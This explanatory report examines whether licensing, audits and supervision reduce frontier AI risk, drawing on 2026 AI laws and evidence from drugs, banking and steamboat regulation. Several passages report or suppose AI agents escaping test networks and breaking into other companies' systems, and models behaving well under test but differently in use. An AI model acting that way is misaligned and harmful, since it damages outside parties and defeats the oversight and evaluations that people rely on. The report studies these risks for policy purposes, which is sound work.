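# Do licensing, mandatory audits and supervisory powers make AI safer?

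## Regulatory powers and how their effects are measured

Governments oversee dangerous industries with a fairly small set of legal powers. They can forbid a firm to act without official permission, require an independent check of its work, or give officials the right to enter its premises, read its records and order changes. They have applied some mix of these powers to banks, drug makers and chemical plants for decades, and are now extending them to developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Several US state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. It is not yet clear whether these powers make AI safer, and almost all the evidence comes from other sectors.

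Some regulatory powers over AI already exist. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In New York, large developers must register by 1 January 2027, publish safety frameworks that explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A law in Illinois also requires independent audits, starting in 2028 according to *United States*, a survey of the new rules by Tam, a lawyer. The Australian government announced on 10 November that it would legislate for independent evaluation of frontier models, incident reporting and a new regulator, but it did not provide a draft bill,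 threshold or starting date (the law firm Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026).

The US Congress has not gone as far. Its members came under pressure to act after OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision) broke into another company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026. One House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither proposal was law at the start of December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that one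 sponsor of the FRONTIER Act was still rewriting it.

### Who checks, when, against what, and what follows

Licensing bars anyone from running a certain kind of firm, selling a certain product or carrying on a certain activity without official permission, which officials can refuse or withdraw. A banking charter covers a firm, a marketing authorisation covers a single medicine, and a permit to train a model above some amount of computing power would cover an activity. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites proposals to license the development of models, their deployment, or the operation of large data centres. A licence for an AI facility may have nothing to do with the safety of models. For example, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended infrastructure licences in its final report, but the standards it had in mind dealt with power, water and location, according to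 Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

Approval regulation is the stricter kind of licensing used for new medicines. Carpenter and Ezell define it by two features: a firm must run tests before it can proceed, and the regulator uses the data from those tests to decide whether it can. Many rules have only one of these features. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report certain test results to the government but gave no official the power to block a release. Other rules set conditions for entering a market without any regulator weighing experimental results. The combination matters because a firm that needs approval has a reason to test more than it otherwise would, and to test in the way the regulator prefers. Economists have modelled this incentive for medicines.

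Supervision is a continuing relationship between a regulator and a firm, with no single moment of decision. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* describes it as combining wide powers to gather information with discretion over how to act on it. Bank supervisors routinely read internal risk assessments, interview staff at any level and look at new products before launch, without first having to suspect an offence. An examination or inspection is one visit or review within that relationship.

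In a third-party audit, a body other than the firm or the regulator checks the firm against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors get deep access to AI developers' non-public information, verify their safety and security claims, and judge their practices against relevant standards. A legally required audit may be much less thorough, because a law can order one while setting weak criteria and giving auditors little access.

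Private monitoring is oversight of a firm by parties with a stake in it, such as creditors, investors, insurers and customers. The state's role is mostly to make the firm disclose what these parties need to know. Brundage and colleagues name investors and insurers among the likely readers of AI audits, so an audit can inform both private monitors and regulators.

| | Who checks | When | Against what standard | What follows a bad finding |
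|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A government office | Before the start, and at any renewal | Conditions written in law | Refusal or withdrawal of permission |
| Approval regulation | A regulator, using tests the firm had to run | Before release or the next stage of development | A level of evidence that the regulator sets | The product stays off the market, or the firm tests again |
| Supervision | Officials with standing access | Continuously | Legal duties, plus the officials' own judgement of what is safe | Advice, then orders, delays or penalties |
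| Third-party audit | An independent body | At intervals, or after a large change | Criteria from a law, a standard or the firm's own safety framework | An adverse report, and whatever the law attaches to it |
| Private monitoring | Lenders, investors, insurers, customers | While they have money at stake | Their own exposure to loss | Dearer credit or insurance, lost business |

Actual laws mix these types. Wills proposes prohibiting training above a threshold of computing power unless the developer submits to supervision, which makes supervision the condition of a licence. According to WLRN, the FRONTIER Act would have a federal official license the independent organisations that assess AI companies. Developers themselves would not need a licence.

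### One developer under each power

Tolland, a hypothetical developer, has trained a large model and, before releasing it, runs copies of it through hacking exercises on an internal network. In its safety framework, Tolland promises that this network has no route to the internet, but an engineer has misconfigured a server and left one open. This failure is similar to the incidents of 2026.

If Tolland needs a licence to operate as an AI developer, officials will have reviewed its managers, finances and security when it applied, perhaps two years before anyone installed the server. The licence helps here only if its conditions cover test networks and someone later checks that Tolland is meeting them. Requiring a permit for each large training run would involve officials closer to the time of the installation, and they could ask about the test network before the model existed.

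Approval regulation at the point of release would do little to stop Tolland's agents from escaping. The regulator could keep the model off the market if the results of the hacking exercises were alarming, but Tolland would have to run those exercises to get approval, and the agents may escape while they are under way.

A supervisor with access to Tolland's logs could notice the outgoing traffic in the week it began and order Tolland to stop the exercises, but only if an official read and understood the logs. An auditor would compare the promise in the safety framework with the configuration of the network. If the audit took place after the engineer's mistake and its terms covered the network, the auditor would find the server and write an adverse report, but somebody else would have to act on it. If the report reached them, Tolland's insurer might raise the premium, and a bank that planned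 to use the model might cancel its contract. Neither bears the loss of the outside company whose computers the agents attack, unless a court makes Tolland pay for it.

### Power on paper, compliance and harm

Studies of regulation may measure what the law allows a regulator to do, whether firms follow the rules, or how much damage occurs. People often quote a finding about one of these as if it were about another.

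Formal power is what the law allows a regulator to do, which can be far more than it has the staff and the will to do. A researcher who scored countries by their statutes would have put the European Commission near the top from 2 August. The unit that evaluates models then had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). *EU blir världens AI-polis*, an article in the Swedish business publication Dagens PS, estimated that it probably needed more than 150 and attributed slow hiring largely to the EU's rigid pay scales. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen,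 the responsible commissioner, said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Three months is a short time, and developers may take more care merely because fines have become possible. Still, a study that relates outcomes to statutes would count those months as a period of full power, even though developers had mostly just received written questions.

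Firms can comply better with a rule without reducing the harm it exists to prevent. In a hypothetical case, AI agents escape from developers' test networks ten times a year, and developers report four of the escapes within 72 hours. A new law then makes such reports compulsory. The next year there are again ten escapes, and developers report all of them on time. Compliance has risen from 40% to 100%, but the number of escapes has not changed, because reporting an escape promptly does not close the route the agent used. The reports could reduce harm later if officials read them and other developers repair the same weakness, but a study would have to measure that effect separately.

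A company may notify a government on time without informing anyone. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI told the Australian government in September that one of its models had breached a government health website in June, by e-mailing a generic inbox that staff checked once a day. That e-mail might have satisfied a rule that required only "notification". Brundage and colleagues similarly fear that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". This is only a warning for now, since the audits that Illinois will require are more than a year away.

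A rule can change how much harm gets recorded, which makes its effect on actual harm hard to measure. A duty to report incidents will usually raise the recorded number, even in a year when the true number falls. Perhaps no one knows the true number. Virkkunen told reporters that developers are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Good researchers therefore look for a measure of harm that does not depend on the firm's own reports, such as deaths, bank failures or injury claims.

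### Why inspected firms can look worse

Even with a sound measure of harm, comparing firms that regulators inspected with firms they did not can be badly misleading, because regulators choose whom to inspect. *How Does Supervision Affect Banks?* (2016), published by the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, points out that supervisors deliberately give more attention to banks that are large, complex or doing poorly. Anyone who ignores this might conclude that supervision makes banks riskier.

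The invented figures below describe an industry of 250 risky firms and 250 safe ones. An inspection halves any firm's chance of a serious accident in the following year. Inspectors visit 200 of the risky firms and 50 of the safe ones.

| | Inspected: firms | Inspected: accidents | Not inspected: firms | Not inspected: accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky firms | 200 | 40 (20%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
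| Safe firms | 50 | 1 (2%) | 200 | 8 (4%) |
| All firms | 250 | 41 (16.4%) | 250 | 28 (11.2%) |

In each of the first two rows, the inspected firms have half the accident rate of the others. In the bottom row, their rate is almost 50% higher. The inspections worked, but the plain comparison makes them look harmful. This is selection bias, which occurs when the process that decides who gets a treatment is also related to the result.

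A researcher who knew which firms were risky could compare firms with similar risk, but usually the researcher knows only part of this. Inspectors act on tips, managers' evasive answers and past problems that were never entered in a database, none of which appear in the data available for adjustment. The bias can also run the other way and make a rule look more effective than it is. Dagens PS reports that most leading Western developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI models, while Meta refused. If the signatories turned out to have fewer incidents, the code might be the reason, or careful companies might be more willing to sign.

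Random assignment removes the problem. If a lottery picks the 250 firms for inspection, each group will contain roughly 125 risky and 125 safe firms, and the groups will also be alike, on average, in characteristics nobody recorded. If inspection has the same effect as before, about 11% of the inspected firms and 22% of the others would then have an accident, so the comparison would correctly show that inspection halves the risk. Chance can still make the groups differ, especially when they are small, which is a serious obstacle in an industry with only a handful of developers. The lottery would also leave about 83 accidents in the whole industry, compared with 69 when inspectors chose their own targets. Regulators can reduce the number of extra accidents by inspecting the worst firms in any case and drawing lots only among the rest.

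When researchers cannot assign treatment at random, they look for a natural experiment, an outside event or rule that treated similar firms differently for reasons unrelated to their risk. The New York Fed economists used the Federal Reserve's district boundaries. Each bank holding company is supervised by one of twelve regional Reserve Banks, depending on where it has its headquarters, and the staff of each Reserve Bank concentrate on the largest institutions in their district. Two banks of equal size can therefore get unequal attention because one has larger banks in its district. Internal records of working hours showed that the five largest in a district received 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than banks of similar size elsewhere that were outside their own district's top five. The method assumes that a bank's rank in its district is not otherwise related to its risk, and the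 records of hours cannot confirm this. An essay on evaluation in The Regulatory Review accordingly ranks randomised experiments first, statistical studies of observed data second, and matched case studies third.

Both methods measure less than a legislator wants to know. An experiment that sends extra inspectors to some firms measures the effect of those visits, but not the effect of the power to inspect, because the other firms also know they could be inspected. The effect of licensing is even harder to measure because licensing normally applies to a whole industry at once, so researchers have to compare places or periods with and without it. Even comparing places works poorly for frontier AI, because the companies that must submit to audits in Illinois also sell their models in Ohio. If an audit leads one of them to repair its safeguards, users in both states will probably get the repaired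 model.

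## What licensing changed in medicine, the professions and steam transport

New medicines go through the most demanding kind of licensing. In the United States, a company first tests a new drug on animals, then registers it with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and begins trials on people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and Phase II and III trials examine safety and effectiveness in patients. FDA officials follow the results at roughly the same time as the company. The company then submits a dossier, often a massive one, of trial results, manufacturing data and other evidence, which the FDA uses to decide whether the company may sell the drug. After approval, the FDA can still demand more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

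Carpenter and Ezell stress that most of the cost of this system comes from the experiments, and very little from the decision itself. They draw on Carpenter and Ting's 2007 mathematical model, in which the firm starts out knowing more about its product than the regulator does, but both see every experiment's result. The regulator also wants stronger evidence before a launch than the firm would.

Suppose a company would sell a drug once it was 90% sure the drug was safe, but the FDA requires 97%. After the first trials everyone is 92% sure. The company would launch now if the FDA had no veto, but instead it has to pay for another trial or give up. If its own scientists privately suspect that the drug damages the liver, they will expect the next trial to go badly, and the company may drop the drug before the FDA has refused anything. Counting refusals therefore understates the veto's effect.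 It also misses safe drugs that companies may drop because they can't afford another trial.

The second incentive is that drug companies need approval from the same regulator again and again. They earn more from their newest products than from old ones, partly because patents expire, so even a very profitable company will soon need another approval. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a good reputation with the regulator can raise the chance of approval and shorten the wait. A company caught hiding one drug's side effect puts the approval of its later drugs at risk. This incentive is weaker for a firm with only one product and no plans for another.

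### How much depends on the test

Two regulators with identical legal powers to veto products can achieve very different things, partly because the effect of a veto depends on how accurate the required test is. Suppose firms submit 1,000 products, of which 50 are dangerous, and the test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. It stops 40 dangerous products and lets 10 through. It also stops 95 of the 950 safe products and passes the other 855. The dangerous share falls from 5% of the products submitted to about 1.2% of the 865 that reach the market.

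| | Dangerous products sold | Safe products blocked | Dangerous share of products sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 50 | 0 | 5% |
| Test catches 80% | 10 | 95 | 1.2% |
| Test catches 30% | 35 | 95 | 3.9% |
| Test catches 80%, and firms hold back half of their dangerous products | 5 | 95 | 0.6% |

If the test catches only 30% of dangerous products, 35 of them reach the market and the dangerous share of products on sale rises to about 3.9%. That is not much better than having no licence, yet the regulator still blocks 95 safe products and firms still pay for the testing. Buyers could end up worse off if official approval makes them less careful. The value of a licence therefore depends mostly on how good its test is. The last row adds the incentive from Carpenter and Ting's model. Some firms never submit a bad product because they expect a good test to expose it, and this halves the danger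 again.

We can't tell from the table alone whether blocking 95 safe products is justified. It probably is for a tenth headache pill, but may well not be for the first treatment of a fatal disease.

Drug regulators have unusually good tests because doctors have studied for decades how drugs injure the liver or the heart, and trials usually include enough patients for ordinary statistical methods to work. Carpenter and Ezell judged in 2024 that the risks of medicines were far better known than those of frontier AI.

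### Drugs and medical devices

The best-known criticism of drug licensing concerns a 1962 law that required companies to prove their drugs worked. The FDA could already keep unsafe drugs off the market. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) used earlier trends to estimate how many new drugs companies would have launched without the law. Actual launches fell by more than half, and he attributed the drop to the law. He found little evidence that the drugs launched after 1962 were more effective than earlier ones, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained.

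Critics replied that launches had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain and attributed only part of the American decline to regulation. Averages over a few years are also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, never went on general sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer kept asking for more evidence under the older law. So Peltzman's study is decent evidence that a stricter veto deprives patients of some useful drugs. It is weaker evidence that the veto has no benefit, and it concerns the addition of an effectiveness requirement in a country that already licensed drugs for safety.

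Grennan and Town's *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020) compares how the European Union and the United States licensed coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open the arteries of the heart. At the time, the European Union required less clinical evidence for medical devices than the United States did, and left approval to private certifiers paid by the device makers. Longer trials help doctors learn which stents are good, but they also delay new stents and make it more expensive to enter the market. Grennan and Town found patterns in the data consistent with valuable learning from the stricter American tests, then built a model of supply, demand and testing to weigh that learning against the delay.

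Grennan and Town could not distinguish the American requirements for stents from the best possible policy in their model. The best trials were at least 16 to 17 months longer than the old European rules demanded, according to their summary on the LSE blog. "Best" here means the greatest total benefit to buyers and sellers, which is not the same as the fewest deaths, and the result depends on the model being right. They also warn against applying it to other products. Still, they estimated the value of both the benefits and drawbacks of stricter testing, and the stricter system came out ahead.

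#### When the regulator hurries

If a licence is valuable because of the test it requires, rushed reviews should let more harmful products through. A 1992 deal between drug companies and the FDA offers a way to check this. The companies agreed to pay large fees, and the FDA promised to decide on most applications by a deadline, which for standard drugs was first 12 months and later 10. By 2008, the fees paid for about half of the agency's $680 million budget for new drug reviews.

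Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that year that drugs approved shortly before the deadline had more problems later. After the FDA found mistakes in their data, they published corrected figures, described in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% (about 13 drugs) later received the FDA's most serious safety warning, a black-box warning, or left the market. Of 226 other drugs, 5% (about 11) did. The original figures were 14% and 3%. Because the numbers of drugs affected are small, reclassifying a few warnings can noticeably change the result.

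In a later, longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first showed that the deadlines changed when the FDA decided. Once urgent drugs had a six-month deadline, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a still-pending one in the sixth month as in the fourth, and approvals then dropped off. There was no such peak before 1992. They then examined 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the year, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with the others.

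The selection problem arises again here, because difficult drugs may take longer to review and so pile up at the deadline whether or not anyone hurries. The comparison group is some evidence against this explanation, since it includes drugs that overran the deadline, probably including some of the hardest cases. But the dispute over the data never ended. Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had objected to the first study, joined Schick and Lanthier in replying to the second in *Time Enough for Safety*. They wrote that the data set contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables, and that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant after they corrected both.

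Evidence from other countries makes the idea of rushed reviews more plausible. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved during these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. Holidays are unrelated to a drug's chemistry, so this is a better comparison than the FDA's own deadlines. However, regulators still choose which files to finish before a holiday, and they might choose badly for reasons other than haste.

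Regulators also lose some of their leverage over a company once they approve its product. The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company does further studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count by Moore and Furberg, who found that companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 such commitments five years after the drugs were approved in 2008. The FDA could in principle withdraw the drugs, but patients already using them would lose access. Conditions are much easier to enforce when a company must meet them before it can sell its product.

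### Midwives, dentists and home repairs

Professional licensing tests a person once, usually through training requirements and an exam, and then lets them work for decades. In the early twentieth century, many American women gave birth at home with a midwife, and many midwives had little formal training. States and cities introduced midwife licensing at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses these differences in timing to estimate how licensing affected deaths in childbirth. Better hospitals and cleaner water might have reduced those deaths everywhere, so only an extra fall in places that had just begun licensing counts as an effect of the law.

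They found that licensing midwives reduced maternal mortality by 7 to 8 percent and may have slightly reduced infant mortality. They call this the strongest evidence so far that licensing can improve consumers' health. The study's design is good, but states that adopted midwifery laws might also have improved other parts of their health services in the same years. The estimated effect of licensing would then include the effects of any improvements the researchers could not measure.

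Results from other professions are less encouraging. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, compared American states with stricter and looser licensing of dentists. They measured quality by the condition of new Air Force recruits' teeth, so they did not have to rely on reports from dentists or patients. Recruits from the stricter states did not have healthier teeth, but dental care there cost more. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied a website where people hire plumbers, painters and other home tradespeople. Customers considered prices and reviews but paid hardly any attention to whether a tradesperson had a licence. Where licensing rules were stricter, fewer tradespeople competed for each job and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied.

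These findings can all be true, because the studies made different comparisons. Anderson and colleagues compared places that licensed midwives with places that did not, at a time when many practitioners lacked basic training. The dental study tested whether stricter licensing did more good in states that all required a licence, so it does not show that states could safely stop licensing dentists. An initial requirement may remove the most dangerous practitioners, even if adding many more may mostly remove competitors.

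The outcomes differ too. A mother's death is unmistakable, but her family could not easily have judged the midwife beforehand. Customers can see whether a wall has been painted well, and on a website they can read earlier customers' reviews. Licensing adds little where buyers can already judge quality fairly well themselves. Ratings may miss some hidden dangers, such as faulty wiring that starts a fire years later, so the website study is better evidence about ordinary quality than about safety.

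The effect of licensing midwives depends on what care is otherwise available. Kiser (2024) studied American births from 1989 to 2021, when some states began to license midwives who were not nurses. Home births rose by 20 to 30 percent, and she found little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. Licensing gave families in these states more choice of provider. The women who responded most were college-educated or had low-risk pregnancies, and the alternative was usually a modern hospital, whereas a hundred years earlier it had often been an untrained midwife.

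### The steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852

If the content of the test is what matters, the clearest way to show it would be to compare two licensing laws for the same industry, one with a real test and one without. The United States unintentionally came close to creating this comparison. In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. That summer Congress passed its first federal safety regulation, which required steamboat owners to obtain a licence based on an inspection.

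The inspection was close to worthless. According to Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994), federal judges appointed local inspectors, who had to examine each boiler twice a year, but the law gave them no criteria. An inspector's only income from the job was the $5 the boat owner paid for each visit. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could only look at the boiler, and could not tell by looking whether the iron would hold. The law also required courts to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

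The people who knew enough about boilers to inspect them also tended to have money in the business, which disqualified them, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review. Judges therefore appointed some inspectors with doubtful credentials, and each inspector decided for himself what was "safe". The *Henry Clay* had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers when disaster struck on the Hudson in July 1852, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a new law 33 days later.

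The second law contained a test. Once a year an inspector had to fill each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. A weak boiler leaks or splits under this treatment, but it does not explode as it would with steam, because water stores very little energy when compressed. The law capped the working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch, so the most powerful boilers had to withstand 165. It also required:

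- boiler plate stamped with the quality of the iron;
- an adequate supply of water to the boiler;
- safety valves, one of them in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it;
- licences for pilots and engineers, some of whom had previously learned the trade in three months.

Inspectors now worked for a federal service, were no longer paid by the boat owners, and could order changes at any time. At the owners' request, Congress dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, so tougher liability cannot explain any fall in deaths after 1852.

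They did fall. Langlois and colleagues combined records of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. The table gives simple averages of their yearly rates, leaving out 1838 because the first law took effect partway through that year.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1837, before any law | 35 | 272 |
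| 1839–1852, mostly under the first law | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860, under the second law | 2 | 28 |

The laws don't account for all of the decline in the table. Explosions had been falling steeply since the 1820s, as boilermakers improved their designs and crews gained experience, and most of the drop after 1838 continues that trend. Langlois and colleagues separated the laws' effects from the trend by estimating the trend and testing whether the rate shifted after each law, while allowing for the age of the fleet and crowding on board. They found no significant shift after the 1838 law. After the 1852 law, explosions were about 65% lower than the trend and the other factors would predict, and deaths were about 83% lower.

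They also projected the earlier pattern forward, as if Congress had done nothing in 1852. Multiplying their projected rates by the distance travelled gives about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, but there were only 47. The gap was widest in 1853, when the actual rate was less than a quarter of the projected one. By 1860 it was a little over half. The law seems to have quickly brought some of the safety that better engineering would have brought later.

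Three other changes at about the same time could have reduced explosions without the 1852 law. Around 1850 many boats were installing a new pump that kept water flowing into the boilers while the boat stood at a dock. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the older pumps stopped with the engine and the water ran low. Glass water gauges were also coming into use. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report on why boilers explode, which included long extracts from experiments it had paid for in the 1830s and had hardly circulated. Langlois and colleagues tested 1848 and 1850 as false dates for the law and found no significant shift at either, which points towards 1852, but eight years of data after the law cannot rule out the other causes. They suspect that research and the spread of its results did more for safety over the whole period than either law.

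These figures also don't show which part of the second law worked. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes new devices, new procedures, reform of the engineers and a new bureaucracy arriving together. Langlois and colleagues credit the pressure test above all. That is plausible because the test directly addressed the weakness that killed people, but they did not measure its effect separately.

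A good test also needs inspectors who will act on the result. The 1852 law left inspections to local officials. In April 1865 the steamboat Sultana, which had a badly patched boiler and was carrying more than 2,400 people, exploded near Memphis and killed an estimated 1,700 or more. According to the law review article, the boiler broke existing rules, and corruption and lax enforcement had let the boat sail. In 1871 Congress put the inspectors under a central authority, set uniform qualifications for them and let them limit the number of passengers. It is harder to tell whether these changes reduced deaths, because the yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues assembled stop in 1860.

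## Whether frontier AI should be licensed, and the US restrictions of 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence from developers who broke its safety standards. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, quotes and criticises the request in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). Microsoft's president made a similar proposal soon after Altman's. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for AI law that included licences for advanced models, but Congress did not enact it.

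Altman's phrase doesn't specify what would need a licence. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes three possibilities: the data centre, the training run and the release. Under a full system, Microsoft would need a licence for a data centre that can train frontier models, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Congress could instead require a single licence, either for the firm at the start, with conditions on everything it does afterwards, or for the release, when a regulator would ask how the firm trained the model. Smith's main conditions are protection against theft, regular tests for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring once the model is in use. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* divides the task in nearly the same way and concludes that a full system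 would almost certainly need new legislation.

Supporters want officials to decide in advance because some harms may be too severe for a lawsuit to put right. Their argument rests on five premises:

- the law can define what needs a licence;
- tests can tell dangerous models from safe ones;
- officials can find out who is developing such models;
- a refusal prevents harm, and does not just move it abroad or to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run;
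- officials use the power to refuse for the sake of safety.

Carpenter and Ezell compared frontier AI with medicines on most of these points. They concluded in 2024 that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet, although new policies or changes in the industry could create them.

### Defining what needs a licence

Patients take the same molecule that the drug company tested and the regulator licensed, but AI developers and their customers keep altering a model after its main training. They fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on specialised material, or connect it to software that lets it browse the web and run programs. If Tolland gets permission to release its model and a customer then fine-tunes it on thousands of chemistry papers, the result may be more dangerous than the model the officials approved. A regulator that requires a new licence for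 every alteration will receive more applications than it can read, but if it never requires one, its approval will soon describe a product that nobody uses any more.

Alterations also make it harder to learn from accidents. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator who learns of an AI incident has to work out which other systems are similar enough for the lesson to apply.

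Several state laws use a training-compute threshold, which gives officials a number they can check and exempts small developers. But training compute is only loosely related to danger. Connecting a model to a web browser, for example, can make it more dangerous without changing its training compute. Critics have also called existing legal definitions of high-risk models both too broad and too narrow.

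Firms are easier to identify than models, since the companies that build the leading models are well known. But licensing firms also leaves a gap, because the company that puts a model into a product is often not the one that built it. The company making the product may remove or add safeguards, and it usually lacks the staff and inside information to test the result properly. The premise therefore holds fairly well for large developers and large training runs, but less well for releases.

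### What a test can rule out

This premise matters most because what a veto achieves depends largely on the error rates of the required test. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that it is also the weakest. Drug regulators have established measures of harm, but AI researchers have no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk.

A model can refuse every dangerous request in testing and still comply with many once it is in wide use. Suppose testers send a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. They can then be 95% confident that it would comply with no more than about one such request in 1,000 (the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests). If attackers send a million dangerous requests a month, that result is still consistent with up to 1,000 successes a month. The true number could be higher, because the calculation assumes that attackers' requests resemble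 the testers', and attackers look for requests that nobody has tried.

Carpenter and Ezell liken red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, to regulators' stress tests of financial institutions. Before the 2008 crisis, those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI tests can also be unreliable because a model may have seen the questions during training. Training may even produce models that behave well under test and differently in use, whereas a drug molecule has the same effects whether or not it is being tested.

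Smith accepts that the science of evaluation is in its infancy but still wants to make licences conditional on it. He would have developers test models at intervals, fund research on better methods, and monitor a released model's inputs and outputs to catch what the tests missed. The history of medicines gives him some support. In 1906 Congress let officials inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but it gave them no veto over most new drugs until the 1930s. The science of clinical trials developed together with the agency that relied on it. This history supports starting with compulsory tests and reports more than it supports basing a veto on today's tests. The one serious objection Carpenter and Ezell see to such a gradual approach is that the worst AI harms might leave no chance to improve the rules afterwards.

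### Finding the developers

The FDA usually knows who is testing a drug, because companies must register it first. Training a frontier model is also hard to hide. It takes a very large data centre, whose operator could report the training, and so much money that few companies can attempt it.

In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written when GPT-4 was the state of the art, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time" because any given capability keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best openly available language models,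 had cost less than $1 million to train, using 384 chips for two months. As costs fell, regulators would have to watch smaller and smaller computers in more and more countries.

A delay of a few years could still be valuable. Training the best model has become more expensive even as older capabilities have become cheap, so the number of firms at the frontier can stay small if the threshold rises as the frontier advances. A delay also lets software companies use a new model to find and fix flaws before attackers can use it to exploit them. This works better against hacking, where a fix can spread within days, than against a biological weapon with no vaccine.

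A regulator can also know that a training run exists without knowing what happens in it. Carpenter and Ezell describe regulators who see the laboratory but only some of its tests, or who see the original model but none of the modified versions. Developers have commercial reasons to share little, and sometimes they have not recorded their own test results.

### Models from abroad and models anyone can download

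Wheeler compares licensing AI with licensing radio. The FCC once shut down an unlicensed station that consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He argues that open-weight models make "pirate AI" just as easy, because users can alter them without anyone's permission. The tools for stopping this are weak. According to the Institute for Law & AI, US export rules generally do not apply to software that its makers have already published without restrictions.

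Strict rules in one country may also drive AI laboratories to a more lenient one. The history of drug regulation is partly reassuring. Europe long had looser rules than the United States, and a race to the bottom would have led the United States to loosen its rules, but Europe tightened its own instead. However, a dangerous drug mostly harms people in the country that allows it, while an AI model hosted in one country can be used to attack computers in another. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international rules matter much more for AI than for medicines.

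A model also still exists after a regulator refuses to license it, and people may want to steal it, whereas hardly anyone would want to steal a drug that failed its trials. Carpenter and Ezell, citing Guha and co-authors (critics of AI licensing) among others, write that little besides intellectual property law and good security stops outsiders from misusing an unreleased model. Smith's answer is to license the data centre and the training run too, with security as a condition, because a thief can take a model before anyone applies to release it.

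The value of a refusal depends on how far the refused model is ahead of the best one an attacker can get without permission. If it is six months ahead, a refusal delays attackers by about six months. There is no delay if another company already offers the same capability.

### What officials do with the veto

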